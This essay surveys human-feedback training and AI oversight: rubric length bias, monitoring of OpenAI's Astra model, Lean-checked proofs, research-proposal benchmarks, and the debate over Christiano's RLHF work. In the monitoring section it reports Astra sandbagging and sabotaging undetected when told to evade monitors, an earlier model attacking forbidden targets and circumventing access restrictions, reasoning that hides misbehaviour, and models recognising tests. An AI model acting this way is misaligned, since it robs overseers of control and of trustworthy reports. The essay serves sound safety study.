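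Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of specific things a good answer should contain. For a question about chest pain, one item might be whether the answer says to call an ambulance. A grader who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge each item. However, a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the items, so rubrics can also favor longer answers, a bias OpenAI found in its 2020 reward model.

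In the Astra card, adjusting for answer length changed which model scored higher on HealthBench, a rubric-based test of medical answers. Before the adjustment, the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and Astra 56.9. OpenAI then subtracted 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and added points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's 1,760, so the adjusted scores were 56.5 for GPT-5.5 and 58.3 for Astra. The adjustment seems sensible, but the ranking depended on OpenAI's choice of penalty.

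OpenAI also tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users reported an error. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about the kinds of errors people notice, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate, because an error that every user accepted would never have entered the test.

### Monitoring how a model works

OpenAI also has models oversee other models while they work. In its coding tool Codex, a second model can block a command that looks unsafe. Another system monitors Astra whenever Astra uses tools, checking for misaligned behavior such as exceeding its permissions. Monitoring can catch problems that don't show in the finished work. For example, a monitor that reads every command could detect an agent suppressing an error message, while a user who sees only the log could not.

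Before release, OpenAI simulated Astra's behavior on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehavior by examining the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers, and Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and OpenAI caught 80 cases. If Astra misbehaved just as often but OpenAI caught only 40, flags would fall by half with no improvement in behavior.

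Tests of the models' behavior suggest that much of the improvement was real. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55% of attempts, and Astra never did. In another, the models ran into a warning or an access restriction while working. Sol looked for a way around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. OpenAI built the second test after Astra's training had ended, so Astra couldn't have learned to pass that test.

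Even if the improvement is real, the comparison doesn't show what caused it, because OpenAI had changed every stage of Astra's training, from the pretraining data to the grading. To find out what the better feedback had contributed, OpenAI would have had to train a second Astra with the old grading and everything else the same, which is expensive for a model of this size.

The monitoring results are more worrying for the third question, whether methods hold as systems become more capable than their evaluators. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected. Because Astra was following instructions, this shows ability rather than inclination. But monitoring had become less reliable from one model to the next, even as measured behavior improved.

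### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and sorted into 372 groups of related results. Mathematicians could not quickly check this much work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven of them relevant and found that only one had a formal proof.

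Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so more than half had no such check.

The day after posting the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the errors in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts did.

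The three withdrawals out of 722 papers, or 0.4%, are weak evidence of how many of the papers are wrong, because nobody had carefully checked them all. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the papers that lacked Lean proofs. Lean would not have accepted an argument that depended on the wrong sign.

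Formal methods can also check proofs that no person could read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small program called the kernel checks the logic of a Lean proof. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The organization that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared full confidence in it.

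Within its limits, this is the best answer yet to the third question. A more capable system can fool a human judge more easily, but it is no more likely to get an invalid step past the kernel, which applies the same rules to every proof. However, the method owes little to human feedback, because the kernel checks whether each step follows logically rather than predicting what people would prefer.

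People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose someone trying to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number. The proof would be trivial, because any even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would accept it even though it doesn't prove the conjecture. A proof could also assume what it was supposed to show. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* guidelines therefore require that a proof use only Lean's standard axioms and that the computer check the file containing the main theorem.

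Experts can disagree about what a statement means even when its proof is beyond dispute. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Five outside physicists compared the Lean code with the problem and were satisfied that it matched. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, objects that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved, unless other properties are established too. This objection is about what the theorem amounts to, which Lean's kernel can't check.

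The explanation that accompanies a formal proof may also be unreliable. OpenAI released a paper and Lean code for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the paper and the code don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the result is true may therefore be studying an argument that the computer never checked.

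For proofs, then, the hard part of oversight is now just understanding the claim rather than following the whole argument. It is not obvious how to do the same for a summary of battery research. Nobody knows how to state formally that a summary includes every experiment that matters, and a computer couldn't confirm from the text alone that the experiments happened as described.

### Judging research proposals

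Researchers also have to decide which projects are worth doing, often years before anyone can know whether they chose well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could make such choices in AI safety. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

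Before the discussions, estimated agreement between researchers was 53%, barely above chance. It rose to 68% for revised judgments in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised agreement to 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of these pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this result could be chance. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance.

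Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions, scoring 69%. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to put too much weight on how directly each one answered it. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

Closing the gap would show that a model could predict what experienced researchers prefer. The answer key is their opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. The benchmark also leaves out pairs on which researchers were unsure or gave similar scores. Such pairs may be common in practice, and the benchmark can't score people or models on them.

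*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. The models often picked up a field's tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the specific approaches that researchers pursued. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the ones that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that the models had not found good ideas that people had missed.

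In the same review, the models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reader who could judge only the presentation would therefore have underestimated the difference. The study didn't compare models trained with and without human feedback, so it doesn't show that training on human approval caused this pattern. It may be easier for a model to learn how a good proposal reads than which experiments will work, whatever its training rewards.

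A model that is poor at choosing research directions could also be poor at grading them. If a company used such a model to grade research proposals during training, the grader might give higher scores to proposals like its own, which would reward the model being trained for repeating the grader's mistakes.

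## What the researchers and their critics say the work achieved

An experiment can measure whether critiques help people find more flaws in a summary, but not whether OpenAI's 2020 summarization project made such experiments happen sooner or mainly helped companies sell chatbots. The evidence on those points comes mostly from the people who did the work and from their critics.

Participants know things that aren't in the papers, such as which prototypes failed and what colleagues believed at the time. They also have reputations to protect, and several now work for organizations with a stake in the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, called RLHF a foundational safety technique when it introduced Christiano as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, but employers tend to speak well of a new recruit's best-known work. Participants have also admitted several times that their plans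 went wrong, and those admissions deserve more weight.

### Christiano's defense of the work

In 2023, Christiano published a defense of his RLHF research from 2017 to 2020. He argued that until somebody builds the basic solution, it's hard to make progress on the more difficult problems of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. In 2017, hardly anyone had tried RLHF. Once researchers had built it, they could find out which of their worries were real, such as the worry that labelers would miss a language model's subtle errors. Christiano thought that a lot of earlier alignment research addressed problems that human feedback solves, or problems that would matter only if learning from people required an impractical number of judgments.

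Christiano also argued that later proposals such as debate and recursive reward modeling reuse parts of RLHF, since they too require a model to learn from an overseer whose judgments are expensive. He added that building RLHF taught researchers how to turn a theory into a working system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, often dismisses plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replied that some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the labelers, and that people can build complicated things in small steps.

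Later research supports the point about shared parts. OpenAI trained its code critic with RLHF, and DeepMind's debate experiment showed a form of the overoptimization that the summarization team had seen in 2020. The point about skills has some support too. When Huang and colleagues reproduced the summarization results, they listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered, which suggests that a team starting from the published description had a lot to learn.

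Christiano didn't claim that all RLHF research is worthwhile. One project he wanted to see next was training AI systems to give more correct answers where overseers can't easily judge the results and no other feedback is available. That is close to the second question, about helping people judge what they can't check unaided, so he evidently didn't think the earlier projects had answered it.

### Starting before the models were ready

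In the comments on his defense, Christiano said the objection he found most compelling was that researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models. Most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and task decomposition to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100.

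Outside estimates put Curie at roughly 7 billion parameters. Christiano didn't say what he was counting, but if it was parameters, the threshold was around 700 billion, four times the size of the largest GPT-3 model.

This matters because a head start on RLHF speeds up later research only if that research can begin. Suppose that RLHF became practical for language models at time $T_{\text{with}}$ because of the team's work and would otherwise have become practical at $T_{\text{without}}$, and that models became capable enough for debate and decomposition at time $M$. The follow-up research needs both, so

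$$\text{time gained} = \max(T_{\text{without}},\, M) - \max(T_{\text{with}},\, M)$$

This example uses 2020 as the date with the team's work and 2022, an invented date, as the date without it. The follow-up research gains two years if models were already capable enough in 2020, one year if they became capable enough in 2021, and nothing if they became capable enough in 2023.

The models may still not be good enough for debate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who led the team before Christiano, said that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays after a couple of turns, while people can debate for hours.

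The formula leaves out what researchers learned without capable models. Beth Barnes found the obfuscated arguments problem by having people debate physics questions before a human judge. According to Irving, she found and fixed a series of other flaws in the debate rules before getting stuck on this one. The discovery is one of the most useful results in the field, and it required neither RLHF nor a large model. It is a good reason to start oversight research early, but not to start with RLHF.

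OpenAI used some of its head start. The team had trained GPT-3 to summarize books by 2021, and OpenAI was testing model-written critiques by 2022. Those projects partly succeeded, so OpenAI probably gained some time on decomposition and critiques, even if it gained almost none on debate.

### The cost of making AI more useful

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Christiano that RLHF had removed an obstacle to commercial products by giving companies a flexible way to stop chatbots from saying embarrassing things, as earlier ones tended to do. He considered it the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He added that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT, which makes it harder to argue that RLHF was about to happen anyway. He argued that ChatGPT's success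 then drew Google and Microsoft into a race, which left less time for safety research and made regulation harder.

Christiano answered that imitating good dialogues would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. His own team had found some evidence against the first claim in 2020, when a small model trained on feedback did better with labelers than an imitation-trained model ten times larger. But the larger model had imitated ordinary Reddit users. Imitating only the outputs that reviewers rated highest is a stronger alternative, and OpenAI had sold a model trained that way. Christiano had seen only modest differences between that model and its RLHF-trained successor.

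The harm to safety depends on how much sooner powerful AI arrives. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release, it would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano also guessed, with little confidence, that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

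Some of the lost time might be regained. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Christiano estimated that if AI development slowed by a year, developers would later make up half to two-thirds of that year. If the same share of a speedup also disappears, eight lost weeks would shrink to about three or four.

Whether this was a good trade depends on what the head start achieved. If it advanced oversight research by a year, losing even two months seems acceptable. But if the models weren't ready and the research didn't advance, there was little benefit beyond what the researchers learned to justify losing even a week. Christiano's admission about scale therefore matters more to this argument than the estimates of ChatGPT's commercial value.

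Another commenter objected that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it made no difference. Christiano replied that most research affects only the timing of events, and that timing matters a lot. The reply is reasonable, but it means he can't dismiss the harm as inevitable and still claim the full benefit, because both come from RLHF arriving a few months or years earlier.

In the podcast interview, he also conceded that alignment is part of what makes AI usable, so improving it contributes to other harms, such as helping an authoritarian government run a country without many people's cooperation. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, though he was unsure because it had also prompted governments to start preparing. He still believed that alignment research would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI development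 by a year.

### Whether RLHF hides problems

Other critics argue that RLHF hides problems instead of fixing them. Training on approval removes behavior that looks bad but leaves bad behavior that looks fine. After training, the absence of bad-looking behavior is much weaker evidence of safety, because training selected for that absence. A company could mistake the better-looking behavior for success and stop looking for a deeper solution.

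Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of models misleading their overseers, which researchers could then study. He expected that without RLHF, companies would patch the same problems in cruder ways.

Later research supports him on the first point. Wen and colleagues could study how a model misleads people under time pressure because they could train one on a stand-in for those people's approval. But his reply is about what researchers can do, so it doesn't answer the criticism about what companies will conclude. In 2025, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because users seemed to like it.

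In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team in 2021 and now works at Anthropic, described how the company looks for hidden problems in its models. Researchers give one model a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown. That model tries to make the model being tested misbehave, and a third judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, but they might just have learned to recognize when they were being tested. Anthropic found training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognize tests and removed it, and the final model was less aware of tests and better behaved. This is some evidence that the models weren't just hiding misbehavior, though it comes from the company that makes them.

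Leike doesn't think this will last. The methods depend on researchers being able to read and understand what the models write, as they currently can. Once they can't, he expects the work to resemble raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also describes most current models as fairly well aligned. Its acknowledgments thank Leike and other colleagues, so the two assessments are not independent.

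### Fixable and fundamental limits

The most systematic criticism comes from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey with 32 authors, most of them at universities. It divides the method's problems into tractable ones, which better methodology could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF to overcome.

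Casper and colleagues class careless mistakes by labelers as tractable, along with showing labelers too little. In one experiment, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and an object instead of reaching for it. Better views could fix that. Two problems they call fundamental are that people can't evaluate difficult tasks well, even with full information and plenty of time, and that models can mislead people into approving bad answers.

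Most of the tractable problems concern the first question, whether human judgment is usable as a training signal, and the two fundamental problems concern the second and third. The survey therefore agrees with the summarization team about where plain RLHF would stop working, and cites OpenAI's critique experiments as evidence.

Casper and colleagues use "fundamental" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. Their list of fundamental problems also includes the tradeoff between the cost and quality of feedback, which affects any project with a budget. They call their distinction soft and say that other safety measures can compensate for fundamental problems. Whether a problem is fundamental also depends on what counts as RLHF. Christiano describes feedback from people and AI working together as an improvement to RLHF, while someone else might call it a replacement. The survey and his defense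 are also compatible because Casper and colleagues focused on RLHF as a way to make deployed systems safe, while he mainly defended it as a basis for further research.

### Whether the approach can work past human level

A more radical objection is that training on human evaluations can't work for superhuman systems at all, so improving it brought people no closer to overseeing them. A model that understood its situation could behave well only while people could correct it. Every experiment on weaker models would look encouraging, and each success would make the approach more popular.

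Christiano accepted that this would be a powerful argument if it were true, because most of the benefits he claimed would then not be real. But he thought that nearly all the specific difficulties begin at some unknown point above human level. Whether models would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures was, he thought, an open empirical question. He believed the existing arguments made this plausible but couldn't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. He also thought that fundamental improvements to RLHF were possible.

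These replies cast doubt on the objection but do not refute it, and Christiano had raised a version of it himself in a December 2022 discussion. He said that if developers used real human evaluators to reduce the risk of a takeover, the method might fail only once systems passed human level, in which case developers would have seen no earlier failures to learn from.

Irving expects a sudden change of this kind, which he calls a phase shift. He says he disagreed about it with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, as early as 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on enough good behavior would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving trusts generalization less, partly because of his experience at DeepMind. A model there had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but after the team also trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

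He also gives an example from Go. A program that trains against a fixed, weak opponent learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes and then loses badly to a strong player. If people are like the weak opponent, more training on their judgments could make a model worse at the real task.

Irving thinks the leading companies' plans, which combine oversight by models, training in good character and close monitoring, could succeed. But he says that no current oversight method is certain to work at scale and that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He has also said that most oversight experiments since Barnes's lacked the statistical power to detect that problem, so it isn't reassuring that they didn't find it. His view carries weight because he helped to invent debate and led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language models. He also has a stake in the question, because he co-founded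 Resolution, a research organization that bases its strategy on the assumption that the companies' experiments aren't enough.

Leike is more optimistic because he wants to solve an easier problem. He thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. People could still read and understand its work, and it could work out how to align something smarter. But he reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on oversight of hard tasks that have no clear-cut answers, and made little progress. He counts automated alignment research among those tasks. He suggests working around the problem by turning parts of the research into measurable scores, or by having models try many ideas and repeat the promising experiments.

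A commenter on Leike's essay objected that copies of one model would make the same mistakes of judgment, and that research requires judgment at every stage, from structuring code to choosing what to plot. Human science relies on different groups making different mistakes. This seems to me a serious problem for Leike's plan, because repeating an experiment won't reveal an error that every repetition shares.

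According to Reed, who interviewed him, Irving also argues that when an experiment in making AI more capable fails, developers get a weak model and try again, but a serious enough alignment failure might not leave them a second attempt. This argument also limits Christiano's case for building complicated systems in small steps.

### What would have happened anyway

Later work varied widely in how much it drew on the summarization project's methods, data and people. The last column of the table is a rough judgment, because nobody can check what would have happened without the project.

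| Later work | What it took from the project | Without the project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT and chat assistants | Method and people | Very likely, perhaps later |
| Book summaries and critiques of summaries | Method and people | Uncertain |
| Studies of overoptimization | An early example of the effect | Likely |
| Reproduction by Huang and colleagues | Method, data and task | A similar study of another task |
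| Weak-to-strong training | Some of the people | Likely |
| Theory of debate | Very little, since it began in 2018 | Almost certain |
| Computer-checked proofs | Very little | Almost certain |

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) probably made only a small difference by itself. Six of the nine people who wrote it had also worked on the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, and if they hadn't returned to summaries, they would probably have fixed the same problems on another task. The more interesting question is what would have happened if this group had never worked on RLHF.

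Others were already using human feedback. In its 2020 announcement, OpenAI listed earlier projects in dialogue, translation, story generation and other areas. Christiano told TIME that a research community, especially in robotics, was already studying how to learn hard-to-specify goals from people, and he called RLHF an early and natural step. In the podcast interview, he said he had expected it to happen at some point and that his work mostly made it happen sooner. This belief is convenient for someone accused of speeding up AI, but it also reduces the credit he can claim.

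OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all adopted RLHF quickly, but this is weaker evidence that it was inevitable than it first appears, because people from one small group helped bring it to all three companies. Amodei and Tom Brown, who both worked on the 2019 paper, later helped found Anthropic. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI, which later produced the summarization paper, and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind.

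The project probably made the most difference to the research on book summaries and critiques, which had mixed results, and the least to the products that made RLHF famous. Companies had a commercial reason to develop RLHF for assistants, but much less reason in 2021 to study how people could judge a summary of a book they hadn't read. The team studied this because it cared about oversight.

Testimony can't make these judgments much more precise, because people can report what they intended and did but have to guess what others would have done without them. Christiano and Habryka both followed ChatGPT's release closely, yet their estimates of its effect differ by a factor of four to eight.

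Their career choices are also hard to interpret. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, mainly to return to theory, which he considered his strength. He had done experimental work partly to help an undeveloped field get started. Irving left industry after eight years and told TIME that, without enough progress on alignment, he needed to work on coordination instead. Christiano's departure could mean that the basic work was done, and Irving's that it wasn't leading anywhere fast enough, but neither is evidence of how many wrong answers a labeler with a critique would accept.
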